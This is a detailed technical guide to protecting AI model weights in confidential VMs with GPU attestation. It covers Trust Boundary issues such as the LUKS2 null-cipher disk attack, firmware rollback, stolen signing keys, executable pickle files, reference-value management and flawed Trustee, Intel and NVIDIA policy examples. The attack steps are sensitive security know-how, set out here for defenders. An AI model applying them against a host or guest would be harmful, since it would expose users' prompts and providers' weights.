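If the host can change a disk's encryption settings, a guest may write its data unencrypted even when the passphrase is secret. LUKS2, a widely used Linux format for encrypted disks, stores these settings in a header on the disk and doesn't authenticate them. *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, reported related vulnerabilities in eight confidential-computing systems.

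The attack uses the "null cipher", an option that returns data unchanged:

1. The host creates a header that specifies the null cipher for both the keyslot and the data.
2. The guest enters its passphrase, and the disk opens because a keyslot with the null cipher accepts any passphrase.
3. The guest treats the disk as encrypted and writes its secrets there in plaintext.

If the guest in the running example saved decrypted weights on such a disk to speed up restarts, the administrator could copy them. The host can also put its own data, such as a different model, on the disk beforehand. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59054* lists network encryption keys among the secrets at risk in dstack, one of the affected systems.

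The maintainers of cryptsetup, the Linux program that opens these disks, replied that LUKS isn't intended to provide integrity in this setting. Version 2.8.1 rejects the null cipher in a keyslot if the passphrase isn't empty. This is only a partial fix, because an attacker who has a header made with the guest's passphrase can leave the keyslot unchanged and switch only the data to the null cipher.

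Trail of Bits advises copying the header into protected memory before checking it, so the host can't change it between the check and its use. The guest can then verify a message authentication code (a hash that depends on a secret key) over the whole header, check each setting, or include the header in attestation. Trail of Bits recommends the authentication code where possible because it detects any change. Flashbots and Fortanix adopted it, while five other projects check the settings. The Confidential Containers project said its affected code was not in production use.

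Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw. But an unpatched guest still has a valid measurement, so the provider has to remove that measurement from its known-good values. Constellation, another affected system, fixed the flaw in version 2.24.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356*. The fix for dstack arrived in version 0.5.4.

Sound encryption settings don't show who created a disk. Red Hat Developer describes an attacker who encrypts a volume, keeps a copy of its key, and seals the key to the guest's virtual TPM so the guest can open the volume automatically. The guest uses the volume normally, but the attacker can decrypt everything on it. To detect this, the guest needs signed evidence of where the volume's key was created.

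### Old versions, stolen keys and executable model files

An image's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the program. Suppose the provider signs version 1.4 of its serving image in March, then releases 1.5 in June because a malicious request can make 1.4 run commands. The administrator can still load version 1.4 into the guest, exploit the flaw and read the decrypted weights.

Pinning the digest of version 1.5 prevents this rollback. If the policy accepts a signing key instead, it also needs a minimum version number, and the signature must cover the image's version number. The minimum has to come from the broker or the measured settings, because if the guest kept it on its own writable disk, the host could restore an older copy of the disk. For the weights, a separate wrapping key for each version lets the broker stop releasing the old version's key.

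A thief with the provider's signing key can sign a new image that copies the weights. If the guest's measured settings accept that key, the launch measurement stays the same and attestation succeeds. Replacing the key changes the measurement, so the provider must update its known-good values and restart its guests with the new settings. Pinning the image digest limits the damage, since the thief would also have to change the pinned value.

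C8s has a similar weakness in its list of allowed images. Anyone who steals the key for signing that list can add a malicious image. The broker lets outsiders retrieve the current list and the one before it, but Asad and colleagues leave a full history for future work. An attacker could therefore add an image, use it, and make two more updates to remove it from view. The broker also has its own key for signing certificates, and someone who stole it could impersonate approved workloads but couldn't decrypt past traffic.

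Even an authentic, current model file can contain harmful code. Files in Pickle, a Python format common in older models, can run arbitrary commands when loaded. Those commands would run inside the guest, with access to the prompts and the decrypted weights. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the numbers and a description of their layout. The measured loader should accept only formats of this kind. Some models also come with Python files that the loader can import. The provider should disable these imports and move any necessary code into the container image.

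Executable model files also undermine the data owner's audit. The owner may have reviewed the serving program's source code and checked its measurement, but a later model file could still introduce code that nobody has reviewed.

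## Producing the known-good values

Every check of the CPU, GPU and guest software ends in a comparison with a value somebody approved beforehand. kvant's *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a cloud operator's account of running confidential containers, says that most deployments spend more effort managing these values than writing policy code. A wrong value can lock out a sound machine, which the customer will notice at once, or admit an unsound one, possibly without anyone noticing.

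### Computing, recording or accepting a value

The provider can compute a measurement from the software's components, record it from a running machine, or accept it from a vendor. Intel describes much the same choices in its guide to writing policies.

| Route | What the provider trusts | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The components, the build tools and the tool that predicts the measurement | A wrong setting gives a value that no real machine produces |
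| Record | That the machine was clean and correctly configured at that moment | A compromised machine's measurement goes on the list |
| Accept | The vendor's signing key, build system and judgement | The vendor approves a flawed release or leaves some values out |

The quickest method is to record the values from a running guest. The provider starts the guest, requests an attestation result and copies the measurements from it. But if an administrator has already replaced the kernel, the altered kernel's hash becomes the approved value and that kernel will pass every later check. The provider should therefore record only on its own hardware. Even then, the value of RTMR0 (the TDX register for virtual hardware and firmware settings) will match the one from the customer's server only if both virtual machines are configured with the same memory and devices.

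For closed firmware, the provider has little choice but to accept the vendor's values. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* explains that NVIDIA's attestation service maintains the GPU values and that Red Hat's version of Trustee forwards GPU evidence to it. Release 1.12 doesn't support checking GPUs locally against values the provider has registered. Red Hat also labels GPU attestation a Technology Preview and advises against using it in production.

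A vendor's list can be correct but incomplete. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, which covers network devices, says that NVIDIA publishes values for each software and firmware release, but only for registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. The provider has to compute or record values for the other registers, or they will go unchecked.

The list can also fall behind. Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration* describes a key-release product with a built-in list of the key digests that identify genuine Azure guests. When Azure introduces a new digest, Anjuna adds it in its next release, though customers can add it themselves before then.

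For the running example, the best plan is to compute the guest's values, accept the chip makers' values for their firmware, and check the computed values against a set recorded from a test server. If they differ, the provider shouldn't register either set until it knows why.

### From source code to a predicted measurement

Computing the known-good values starts with a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into the same file every time. Ordinary builds rarely do this because they write the time into files, pack files in whatever order the disk returns them, and download the newest version of each library. The provider has to fix all three problems, then build the image on two separate machines and check that the hashes match.

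The known-good values will not match if even one byte on the guest's disk differs, because that changes the disk's root hash and therefore RTMR2 on TDX and the launch digest on AMD.

The provider next publishes the digests of the firmware, kernel, initial disk and root file system, and gives the files to a tool that predicts what the processor will report. Confidential Containers (2024) describes a tool for AMD that calculates the launch measurement offline from the firmware, kernel, initial disk and a few platform parameters. It needs no AMD processor because the hashing rule is public. For TDX, a tool has to calculate MRTD from the firmware and predict which events the guest will record in each runtime register.

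The platform parameters are easy to get wrong. On AMD they include the number of virtual processors, so the provider must either fix that number or register a value for each number it allows. Some values also depend on choices made by the program that launches the virtual machine. In *Virtual Machine attestation on Arm CCA*, a conference talk about Arm's equivalent technology, Brucker says that how to calculate them isn't obvious for every kind of guest and that doing so sometimes requires help from that program.

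### Red Hat's veritas tool

Red Hat packages the prediction step in a command-line tool called veritas, which runs in a container. The user specifies that the guest will run on a bare-metal server, names the processor technology with the `--tee` option, and supplies a file of credentials for Red Hat's image registry and the initdata file, a start-up document whose hash the host registers at launch. The tool produces a configuration file for Trustee's reference value service, which stores the known-good values. After the user applies this file to the cluster, the new values take effect without a restart, though this can take several minutes. Red Hat tells users to check that the values match their platform and software versions, and to run the tool again after an upgrade.

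Until somebody does this, the list is empty. Installing Trustee creates the configuration file but leaves its values blank.

The values the tool relies on are fairly new. According to Red Hat's issue tracker, its build pipeline didn't calculate launch values for the initial disk or publish them to Trustee, and Red Hat scheduled that work for release 1.12. In February 2026, Red Hat still listed as unresolved the follow-up task to document the new values and test them end to end, *Test reference TEE measurements for the initrd to do remote attestation*. A provider that uses veritas should therefore compare its output with a measurement from a real guest.

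Calculating the values by hand can also introduce errors. Initdata can specify SHA-256, SHA-384 or SHA-512 as its hash algorithm, while the launch field holds 32 bytes on AMD and 48 on TDX. Instructions for release 1.11 mixed SHA-256 with SHA-384, and according to Red Hat's tracker, the initdata check then failed. The instructions also mentioned TPM registers, which the intended bare-metal servers don't have. These mistakes locked out good guests, but a user in a hurry might respond by removing the check.

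The tools need the same care as the guest, because correct values are no help if an altered verifier approves every machine. Red Hat's example refers to veritas by a movable tag, 1.12, instead of a digest. NVIDIA found that Trustee's installation file for version 0.21.0 still fetched whatever images were tagged "latest", including the image of the reference value service. NVIDIA then published the digests that match the release.

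### Registering the values

Trustee's reference value service accepts messages that contain a version, a type and the data itself. A small program called an extractor reads each type. Confidential Containers' *Reference Value Provider Service* lists three:

- The sample extractor stores whatever values it receives and checks no signature. It is always on.
- The in-toto extractor reads signed records of how somebody built a piece of software, and it verifies the signatures. Users have to enable it when they build the service.
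- The SWID extractor reads reference integrity manifests, such as NVIDIA's for GPU firmware, but doesn't verify their signatures.

Whoever registers an NVIDIA manifest has to check its signature first, because a forged manifest could add an attacker's hash to the list of known-good values. Values from these manifests expire after 12 months by default, so a working GPU may fail attestation if the provider forgets to renew them. The service keeps its values in memory unless the user configures disk or database storage, so a restart can leave the list empty.

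Confidential Containers' *Reference Values* describes two ways to register values. The first uses Trustee's administration client, which requires the administrator's private key and uses the sample extractor. The second uses a separate tool that connects directly to the reference value service without that key and can use any extractor. In *RVPS Improvements Brainstorm*, Trustee maintainer fitzthum (2024) wrote that the service's endpoints "aren't particularly secure."

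Anyone who can write to the list can approve a machine, so the provider should keep this service off the open network and inaccessible to the customer's administrators. kvant goes further and runs Trustee inside an IBM system that protects it from the operator's own staff.

Registration would be easier if vendors and verifiers shared a format. One candidate is CoRIM, an IETF draft for describing known-good values. NVIDIA already uses CoRIM's measurement format, CoMID, for network devices. In a December 2024 discussion, one of Trustee's developers advised waiting because CoRIM wasn't yet stable and had no open-source implementation in Trustee's programming language. Howard and Fossati (2025) have drafted a companion format, CoSERV, that lets a verifier query a service for the values it needs.

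### When a value is missing

Trustee doesn't stop with an error when a known-good value is missing. In Red Hat's sample attestation policy, every guest starts with a score of 33 for its software, 97 for its hardware and 36 for its configuration. Scores from 2 to 31 are "affirming", 32 to 95 are "warning", and 96 or more are "contraindicated", the worst result. The worst score determines the overall status.

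For AMD guests, the policy changes each score to a passing one (2 or 3) only if the evidence matches the registered values, so an empty list of values gives a contraindicated verdict. For TDX guests, the hardware score passes if two fields in the quote match constants written into the policy. The software score stays at 33, so a genuine TDX guest gets only a "warning" when the list is empty.

A partly filled list can lead to the same status on AMD. If the provider registers the firmware versions and settings but forgets the launch measurement, the hardware and configuration pass but the software score stays at 33. In either case, a release rule that refused only contraindicated guests would send the model key to a guest running any software, so the rule has to require an "affirming" status.

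Trustee may release the key even after a contraindicated verdict, because a separate rule governs its release. According to Confidential Containers, Trustee's default release rule allows any request whose evidence doesn't come from the fake test device. With an empty list and the default rule, Trustee will give the key to any guest on a genuine confidential processor, whatever software it runs.

Red Hat's Permissive profile, intended for development, allows all requests, while its Restricted profile enforces access controls. In one of Red Hat's sample release rules, the condition requiring an affirming CPU verdict never blocks a request, because the default answer is "true" and applies whenever the condition fails.

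A registered value is also useless if the policy doesn't read it. For TDX guests on Azure, Red Hat's sample policy checks five virtual TPM registers, but the lines that compare the TDX module and the guest firmware are commented out, so registering correct values for those two has no effect.

### How outsiders can check the values

The customer in the running example has to trust the guest with its prompts, so it needs to know what software an approved hash represents. If the provider publishes the source code and build instructions, the customer can read the code, build the image and compare the result with the published value. A provider that won't publish its code can let an independent auditor do this instead.

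Cloud platforms vary widely in how open their firmware is. Practical CoCo's *Platform Baselines*, an anonymous 2026 comparison, grades firmware on a scale that starts at R0 for opaque. It gives R0 to Google's TDX guests and Azure's AMD guests, R1 to Azure's TDX guests and R4 to Amazon's AMD guests. KRAB Framework's *Platform Baselines*, also anonymous, explains the R1 grade. Microsoft publishes the source of the privileged layer in Azure's TDX guests, but outsiders can't reproduce the build, so they can't confirm that the published code produced the measured file.

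KRAB Framework also objects that Google's closed hypervisor controls what enters the TDX launch measurement, but the host loads the first pages on every TDX machine, and the processor hashes whatever the host loads. The more serious obstacle is that outsiders can't see the source code of the hashed firmware. In the running example, the provider can choose open-source firmware such as OVMF and build it itself.

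Even if auditors can read the source code and rebuild the published image, the provider could quietly approve a different image for a particular customer. A public append-only log makes this harder to hide. The log's operator arranges all entries in a hash tree and signs the root. Anyone can then check that an entry is in the log with a short proof, about 20 hashes for a million entries. A second kind of proof shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in the older one, so the operator can't delete an entry unnoticed. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outside monitors need to compare the signed roots they receive.

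Apple publishes the measurements of Private Cloud Compute's production software in such a log and releases the software images for researchers to inspect. A user's device sends requests only to servers that can prove they run software listed in the log.

The device's refusal is essential. A log can't prevent Apple from adding a malicious release, but it forces Apple to do so in public. In the running example, if nobody checked the provider's log, the key broker could still accept an unlisted measurement, so the customer's software has to check the guest's measurement against the log before sending a prompt.

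### The CENSUS tests on Google Cloud

In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes how it tried to check a complete system from the outside, using early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The team packed the kernel, initial disk and command line from a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image into a single file, started a guest from it, and compared the reported measurements with expected values.

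| Component | Result |
|---|---|
| Guest firmware (MRTD) | Matched with Google's tool, but the source is closed |
| Virtual hardware and settings (RTMR0) | No expected value calculated |
| Combined kernel file (RTMR1) | Exact match |
| RTMR2 | All zeros, as expected for this way of booting |
| Intel's quoting enclave | Rebuilt from source with the same hash |
| TDX module | No official means of rebuilding it |

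The quoting enclave, the program that signs TDX quotes, was the clearest success. Intel publishes its source and a build environment with fixed tool versions, and the copy CENSUS built had the same hash as the one Intel signed. But CENSUS also found that a build script reuses an old environment if one exists, so a second build can differ from the first.

Intel offered nothing comparable for the TDX module, which isolates the guest and assembles its report. CENSUS concluded that outsiders have to treat the module's hash as a black box. Google supplies a signed file for checking the guest firmware, so the user is accepting Google's value.

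CENSUS seems to overstate its results when it calls them strong evidence that users can reliably calculate measurements in advance. The team describes extracting its expected values from the guest's own event log, so a match shows only that the log agrees with the quote. An independent prediction would start from the kernel file. The team also left out RTMR0, which it considered harder to reproduce.

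Known-good values cannot solve some of the problems that CENSUS raises. It argues that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each server's signing key, so a dishonest Intel could sign a false quote containing every approved measurement, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. CENSUS also reports a bug in Intel's attestation service and advises users to compare the values in Intel's token with those in the original quote.

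Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU didn't work on Google Cloud at the time, so the team linked the two attestations itself. It put the hash of a server certificate in the CPU quote and requested the GPU result over a connection that used this certificate. The program in the guest chose the GPU's nonce, so the user had to trust that program to ensure that the GPU report was fresh.

Some of this has become easier. By May 2026, Intel's service could replay the boot logs and compare the firmware and kernel with values supplied by the customer, which CENSUS had to write its own code to do. The draft by Kostal and colleagues now describes a joint result for TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, but for Azure, not Google Cloud. Neither change lets outsiders rebuild the TDX module, and Practical CoCo still rated the firmware of Google's TDX guests as opaque in 2026.

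### Nine entries, 24 combinations

Correct values can still approve a machine that nobody has tested. Suppose the provider has approved three guest images, two NVIDIA drivers, two GPU firmware versions and two CPU firmware levels. If it keeps a separate list for each component, it has 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9 entries. A machine passes if each of its parts is on the right list, so the policy accepts 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The provider may have tested only these four:

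| Guest image | Driver | GPU firmware | CPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The customer's administrator decides which image to start and which firmware to install, and can therefore choose any of the other 20.

An untested combination often fails. CENSUS installed version 565 of NVIDIA's driver where the deployment guide specified 550, and the guest's kernel crashed. An untested combination that runs normally may be worse. Suppose image 3 leaves out a safety check because GPU firmware 2 performs it. A server with image 3 and GPU firmware 1 would then skip the check, even though both components are on their lists.

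Building the driver into the image reduces the number of possible combinations from 24 to 12, because the image's hash then fixes the driver. All 24 remain possible if the guest installs its driver from a separate container.

Red Hat's sample policy uses a separate list for each of the four AMD firmware version numbers it checks, even though all four belong to one processor. If the provider approves two firmware releases and all four numbers differ between them, the lists accept 16 combinations for the CPU firmware alone.

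fitzthum acknowledged that Trustee's format might make specific combinations "slightly harder/impossible" to express. He distinguished a set of values that belong together from a list of alternatives for each field, and proposed named groups so that a policy could use either. The current service accepts any JSON value, including a structured record, so the provider can now register each row of the table as one entry.

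When the row includes a GPU, the provider has to compare the whole row in the release rule, because only that rule receives the results for both devices. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* explains that Trustee evaluates its attestation policy once for each device, so the evaluation of the CPU can't take the GPU's firmware into account, or vice versa.

NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* is a useful guide to what else to record about a tested system. Besides the items in the table, it includes the server model, firmware settings, host kernel, container runtime and policy versions, and lists who is responsible for each group of items.

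Approving whole combinations takes more work than keeping separate lists. With separate lists, the provider can admit a new CPU firmware level by adding one entry. With combinations, it would need up to 12 new rows to allow that level with every existing image, driver and GPU firmware version, and it would have to test each row before the customer could install an urgent security fix. For the single server in the running example, a few rows are enough, and the extra testing is worth it. A provider with hundreds of sites might reasonably set a minimum CPU firmware level and list exact combinations only for the image, driver and GPU firmware.

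## Writing the rules and releasing the key

Matching a known-good value doesn't release anything by itself. The provider still has to decide which verdict opens which key, and the broker has to apply that decision at the right moment in a longer exchange. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the exchange into twelve steps. For the running example, they are:

1. The provider builds and signs the serving image.
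2. It encrypts the 140 GB of weights and writes the release rule.
3. The supplier of the confidential-computing software and the operator of the platform register the known-good values.
4. The operator prepares the firmware, the GPU and the Kubernetes cluster.
5. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable server.
6. The Kata runtime starts the pod inside a measured guest.
7. A program in the guest, the Confidential Data Hub, asks the broker for the model key.
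8. A second program, the Attestation Agent, obtains a nonce and collects the evidence.
9. The broker has the verifier check the evidence against the known-good values and the policy.
10. The broker sends the key into the guest over a secure channel.
11. The guest decrypts the weights in protected memory.
12. The serving program starts to accept requests.

The third step needs changing here because the customer operates the platform and could otherwise approve an altered guest. The provider should register the values itself and ask the customer only for facts such as the number of virtual processors.

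### From the first request to the key

Steps 7 to 10 take several messages, which Red Hat (2026) traces for its version of Trustee. The guest first contacts the broker, which replies with a challenge and a session cookie. The guest then collects its evidence, starting with the GPU. According to Confidential Containers, the guest puts a hash of the GPU evidence into the CPU report so that nobody can swap or drop the GPU report on the way.

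The broker forwards everything to the verifier. The verifier's built-in code checks the CPU report, and NVIDIA's remote service, NRAS, checks the GPU report. The verifier then applies its policies and signs a token containing the results, which the broker passes to the guest. The guest requests the key only after receiving this token. It gives the key's name, for example `default/model-key/v2`, and sends the cookie with the request. The broker finds the token for that session, applies the release rule to the token and the name, and returns either the key or an error.

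One attestation can therefore serve several requests. The guest might fetch the public key for checking the serving image's signature, then a key to decrypt the image, then the model key. The broker applies the release rule to each request, so the rule can set different conditions for each key.

### What each policy decides

Trustee uses separate policies to evaluate evidence and to release keys. The attestation policy compares measurements with known-good values and grades the machine. It depends on how the guest boots, so it rarely changes, and Confidential Containers expects most of its users to keep the default. The release policy uses the machine's grades and the name of the requested key to allow or deny release. It may change with every new model or customer. Both policies use Rego, the language of the open-source rule engine Open Policy Agent.

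The container agent inside the guest uses a third set of rules to refuse requests from the host. kvant points out that if those rules let the host replace them, the host can loosen them first and then make a request they used to forbid.

This separation keeps hardware details out of the release rule. But if the rule depends only on the grade, every gap in the policy that produced the grade is also a gap in the release rule.

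The verifier can grade each device on eight aspects, including its hardware, its configuration, the programs it loaded and its file system. A score of 0 means that the verifier makes no claim about that aspect, and it falls in a fourth tier, "none", alongside affirming, warning and contraindicated. In a sample token from Red Hat, the CPU has affirming scores for hardware, configuration and executables, and 0 for the other five aspects, including the file system. The CPU's status is still "affirming", so an affirming status covers only the aspects that the verifier examined.

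Red Hat writes that its default release rule requires affirming scores in all groups, for both the CPU and the GPU. Taken literally, that would reject Red Hat's own sample, which has five scores of zero, so the rule presumably tests each device's overall status. An example rule from Confidential Containers requires an executables score of exactly 2, so it would reject Red Hat's sample, whose score of 4 is also affirming.

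Those two mistakes would lock out sound machines. A simpler example in the same documentation is more dangerous to copy because it releases a secret if the `cpu0` entry is affirming, without checking the GPU's entry. That is reasonable for a guest without a GPU, but in the running example the broker would send the model key to a guest whose GPU had failed attestation.

### A release rule for the running example

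The rule below is for an Intel server with one GPU. Its names are shorter than those in real tokens, and `input.broker` holds values that the broker itself supplies. Each row of `data.tested` is one combination of software and firmware that the provider has tested.

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.broker.path == "default/model-key/v2"

    input.cpu.status == "affirming"
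    input.cpu.debug == false
    input.cpu.tcb_status == "UpToDate"

    count(input.gpus) == 1
    gpu := input.gpus[0]
    gpu.status == "affirming"
    gpu.measres == "success"
    gpu.secboot == true
    gpu.dbgstat == "disabled"

    some row in data.tested
    input.cpu.measurements == row.measurements
    input.cpu.initdata == row.initdata
    input.cpu.tcb_svn == row.tcb_svn
    gpu.hwmodel == row.hwmodel
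    gpu.driver == row.driver
    gpu.vbios == row.vbios

    input.cpu.report_data == input.broker.expected_report_data
    gpu.nonce == input.broker.nonce
    input.broker.nonce_age <= 300
}
```

Every line in the block must hold, or `allow` keeps its default value of false. A second `allow if` block would be another way to obtain the key, so adding one can only widen access.

| Condition | What could pass without it |
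|---|---|
| Path | An approved guest asking for any other key the broker holds |
| CPU status | A guest that the verifier faulted for something no other line tests |
| Debug off | The approved guest, with its memory open to the host |
| `tcb_status` (security version) | A processor with published flaws |
| GPU count and state | A GPU with altered firmware or open debug facilities |
| Measurements | Any guest software that the verifier's own policy accepts |
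| Initdata (image digest) | The approved guest running somebody else's container |
| Other values in the row | A combination nobody has tested |
| `report_data` (binding) | A GPU report from another server, or an attacker's public key |
| Nonce and its age (freshness) | A GPU report recorded before somebody changed the firmware |

The rule doesn't include the image digest because the initdata hash already covers it through the agent's rules. In Red Hat's sample token, the 32-byte initdata hash is followed by 16 zero bytes to fill the longer TDX field, so the row has to contain the padded value.

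The broker calculates `expected_report_data` from its nonce, the guest's public key and the GPU report. It does this in ordinary code because Rego has no built-in function for a plain SHA-512 hash. Intel's attestation service also accepts Rego policies, but it allows only a short list of functions, and none of them computes a hash. A provider that uses Intel's service therefore has to check the binding elsewhere. Trustee handles binding and freshness in its own protocol, so its users don't have to write those checks.

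A missing claim also makes its line fail, but only if the author words the condition carefully. If the token has no debug claim, `input.cpu.debug == false` fails, but the similar-looking `not input.cpu.debug` succeeds. Claims can be missing for harmless reasons. For example, NVIDIA advises users to turn off Trustee's verbose tokens if a guest has so many devices that the token exceeds the size limit for web headers. The shorter token might then lack claims that a rule relies on.

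### The same rule without the security version check

Suppose the provider deletes the `tcb_status` line. The rule still requires an affirming CPU and the exact firmware level the provider tested, so it looks strict. That level was current in March, but in June Intel publishes an advisory about a flaw in it, and the level's official status changes to "OutOfDate". The customer's administrator doesn't install the fix.

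The row in `data.tested` still matches because nothing on the server has changed. Whether the CPU still counts as affirming depends on how the verifier's policy treats outdated firmware, and someone other than the provider may have written that policy. If the policy accepts outdated firmware, the broker keeps releasing the key to a server with a publicly known flaw, which the administrator may be able to use against the guest.

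### Reading the draft's sample token

The draft by Kostal and colleagues includes a sample token with this combination, an affirming CPU with outdated firmware. The token is an illustration, not output from a real machine. Its profile field contains a placeholder sentence instead of an address, and its issue time is in October 2022, three years before the token becomes valid in December 2025. The GPU's model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while the firmware comparison lists parts of a GB100, a Blackwell chip. Because the token is only illustrative, these contradictions aren't evidence of how Microsoft's, Intel's or NVIDIA's services behave.

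They do make the token a good exercise for a policy author. The overall status is "affirming", as are the separate statuses of the CPU, the guest and the GPU, and the claim that all parts are bound is "true". A rule that read only those fields would release the key. The details are less reassuring:

| Detail | Value in the sample | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| CPU security level | "OutOfDate", with two Intel advisories | The hardware score is still an affirming 2 |
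| Unmatched GPU entries | Fuses and firmware microcode | The verifier had no known-good values for them |
| Attested TPM registers | 0 to 7 | Later registers may hold the command line and initdata |
| Code-signing enforcement | Disabled | The guest may load unsigned programs |
| Key for delivering secrets | Two different values under one name | The broker could encrypt to the wrong key |
| Period of validity | 28,800 seconds | The broker could accept the token for eight hours |

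The draft calls a GPU entry "mismatched" if it differs from the known-good value and "unmatched" if no known-good value exists. The sample's mismatched list is empty, so a rule that checked only that list would accept firmware that had never been compared with a known-good value. The rule should require both lists to be empty, or name the unmatched entries that the provider has decided to tolerate.

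Registers 0 to 7 generally cover the firmware, the boot loader and the secure boot settings. Linux boot loaders commonly record the kernel command line in register 8 and the initial RAM disk in register 9, and Confidential Containers uses register 8 for initdata. A provider that relies on any of these measurements cannot check them with the sample token.

Because the token lasts eight hours, a broker that relies on its expiry time could release the key to a guest whose approval the provider has since withdrawn. If the provider removes a guest image from its list at noon, a guest that attested at 11:55 could still receive the key until 19:55. Intel's own sample token lasts 300 seconds. The broker can set a shorter limit, and it should measure that limit from when it issued the nonce, because dates inside a token can be unreliable, as the sample's issue time shows.

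The draft defines the nonce at the top of the token as evidence that the verifier's response is fresh, while the nonce in the GPU's entry shows that the GPU's evidence is fresh. A broker that checked only the top-level nonce could accept a new verdict on an old GPU report.

The draft's definitions and its sample also use different names for some fields. For example, the certificate status is `ocsp_crl_status` in the definitions but `ocsp_status` in the sample. The provider should therefore base its rule on tokens from the verifier it will use.

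### Defaults that admit too much

A provider that installs standard software and changes nothing gets one of these rules:

| Software | What passes by default |
|---|---|
| Trustee, standard release rule | Any request whose evidence doesn't come from the fake test device |
| Red Hat's Trustee, Permissive profile | Every request |
| Red Hat's Trustee, Restricted profile | A guest whose CPU and GPU are both affirming |
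| Intel's attestation service | Evidence that Intel can verify, whatever software it describes |

Red Hat's two profiles differ by one word in a configuration file. The running example needs at least the Restricted profile. Even that profile doesn't compare tested combinations, so the provider should replace its release rule with one like the rule above.

A signed token issued under Intel's default policy is easy to misread as proof that the machine is trustworthy. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) explains that this policy checks only whether the evidence can be verified, and it tells customers never to rely on the policy alone. Customers can add their own policies, but by default the service still issues a token when the machine fails them, listing the failed policies in `policy_ids_unmatched`. The service withholds the token only if the request turns on the `PolicyMustMatch` option.

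The broker should require the provider's own policy to appear in the token's list of matched policies, with the right identifier and hash. The broker can also use the hash to check whether anybody has edited the policy since the provider uploaded it. Refusing any token that lists an unmatched policy isn't enough. According to Intel, the token has no lists of matched and unmatched policies if only the default policy ran, so a client that left out the provider's policy would get a token with no failures in it.

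Sample rules can be as risky as defaults, because people copy them. NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, from the early documentation of its attestation software, offers a rule with this core:

```rego
every result in input {
    result["x-nvidia-device-type"] == "gpu"
    result.measres
}
```

NVIDIA describes it as checking that all measurements match the expected values. But the last line tests only whether `measres` exists and isn't the value `false`. Because `measres` is a text field, any text passes, including "comparison-fail", the value Intel's sample token gives for a GPU that failed its comparison. Other checks in NVIDIA's software may still stop such a GPU, but this rule wouldn't. The line should read `result.measres == "success"`, since "success" is the field's value when the measurements match.

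The rule's second flaw is that it would pass a request with no GPU claims, because Rego treats a statement about every item in an empty list as true. The worked rule avoids this by counting the GPUs first.

Since that early version, NVIDIA has released version 1.0.0, in January 2026, and its archive lists 1.2.0, from March, as the latest. Code that copied the old rule still has both flaws unless someone has corrected it.

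Intel's page has faulty examples too. One GPU policy requires the "measurements match" claim to be false and the number of mismatches to be zero, so it would refuse a sound GPU. Another is meant to accept versions 2 and 3 of the TDX module:

```rego
seamsvn := [2,3]
seamsvn[tdx.tdx_seamsvn]
```

Rego reads the number in brackets as a list position, counting from 0, so the test succeeds for versions 0 and 1 and fails for 2 and 3. Intel's example policy never matches anything, because other lines put quotation marks around the claim names and so compare fixed strings. A user who removed the quotation marks to make it work would have a policy that accepts only the old versions. The correct test is `tdx.tdx_seamsvn in seamsvn`.

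### Who should run the verifier and the broker

An attacker who controls the broker can take the model key without attesting anything, and one who controls the verifier can approve any machine. The customer in the running example should therefore run neither. NVIDIA recommends running Trustee in a separate trusted environment in production, but allows it to run in the same cluster for development. The Confidential Containers project says that any Kubernetes cluster running Trustee must be trusted.

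The provider is the natural choice for both. It already has the weights, so running the broker doesn't give anyone new access to them. Trustee also doesn't need confidential hardware or a GPU. The customer still needs its own verifier, or a third party's, for the check it makes before sending a prompt.

Intel's service combines results from two verifiers that Intel calls independent, but each checks only one of the chips, so an error by either could let a bad machine through. To have each chip checked by two verifiers, the provider would have to require matching results for both chips from its own verifier and Intel's service. Intel can also use a local copy of NVIDIA's verifier, which avoids the call to NRAS, but Intel says its error handling in this mode still needs work.

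Wherever Trustee runs, its administration key needs as much protection as the model key. Anyone who has the administration key can replace the release rule with the built-in "allow all" rule in a single command. Trustee's Docker installation generates this key automatically and stores it in a file on the server. The provider should move it elsewhere and require two people to approve each change to the rules.

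Trustee also stores secrets as ordinary files by default, so anyone who can read the broker's disk can copy the model key. The provider can store the key in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys, but Trustee retrieves it in plaintext, so an attacker who controlled the running broker could still read it from memory.

The guest also has to know that it is talking to the real broker. Set-up examples from Confidential Containers and NVIDIA give the broker's address with plain `http`, which would let the host answer in the broker's place even if initdata fixes the address. kvant prevents this by putting the broker's TLS certificate in initdata too. The encrypted connection also has to end inside the environment that runs Trustee. If a load balancer in front of that environment decrypts the traffic, anyone who controls the load balancer can read or change the messages.

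kvant describes the chain of trust it gets from running Trustee on protected IBM hardware as "something close to unbreakable". That is too strong. The arrangement replaces trust in kvant's administrators with trust in IBM's hardware and in the people who approve Trustee's software and rules. Somebody also has to attest the machine that runs Trustee, using a verifier that runs somewhere else. For a provider guarding its own model, a well-managed server on its own premises is simpler and probably sufficient. A company that holds keys for many providers has a better reason to use protected hardware, because its customers would otherwise have to trust its staff with all their models.

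## Testing the policy and updating it

Releasing the model key to the approved guest in the running example shows only that the rule accepts a good machine. A rule that allowed every request would pass the same test. The provider also has to test machines that should fail, each differing from the approved one in a single respect. If a test server has both an unapproved kernel and a GPU in ordinary mode, the kernel check alone may cause the broker to withhold the key, and the provider could fail to notice that the GPU check is missing.

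### Breaking one condition at a time

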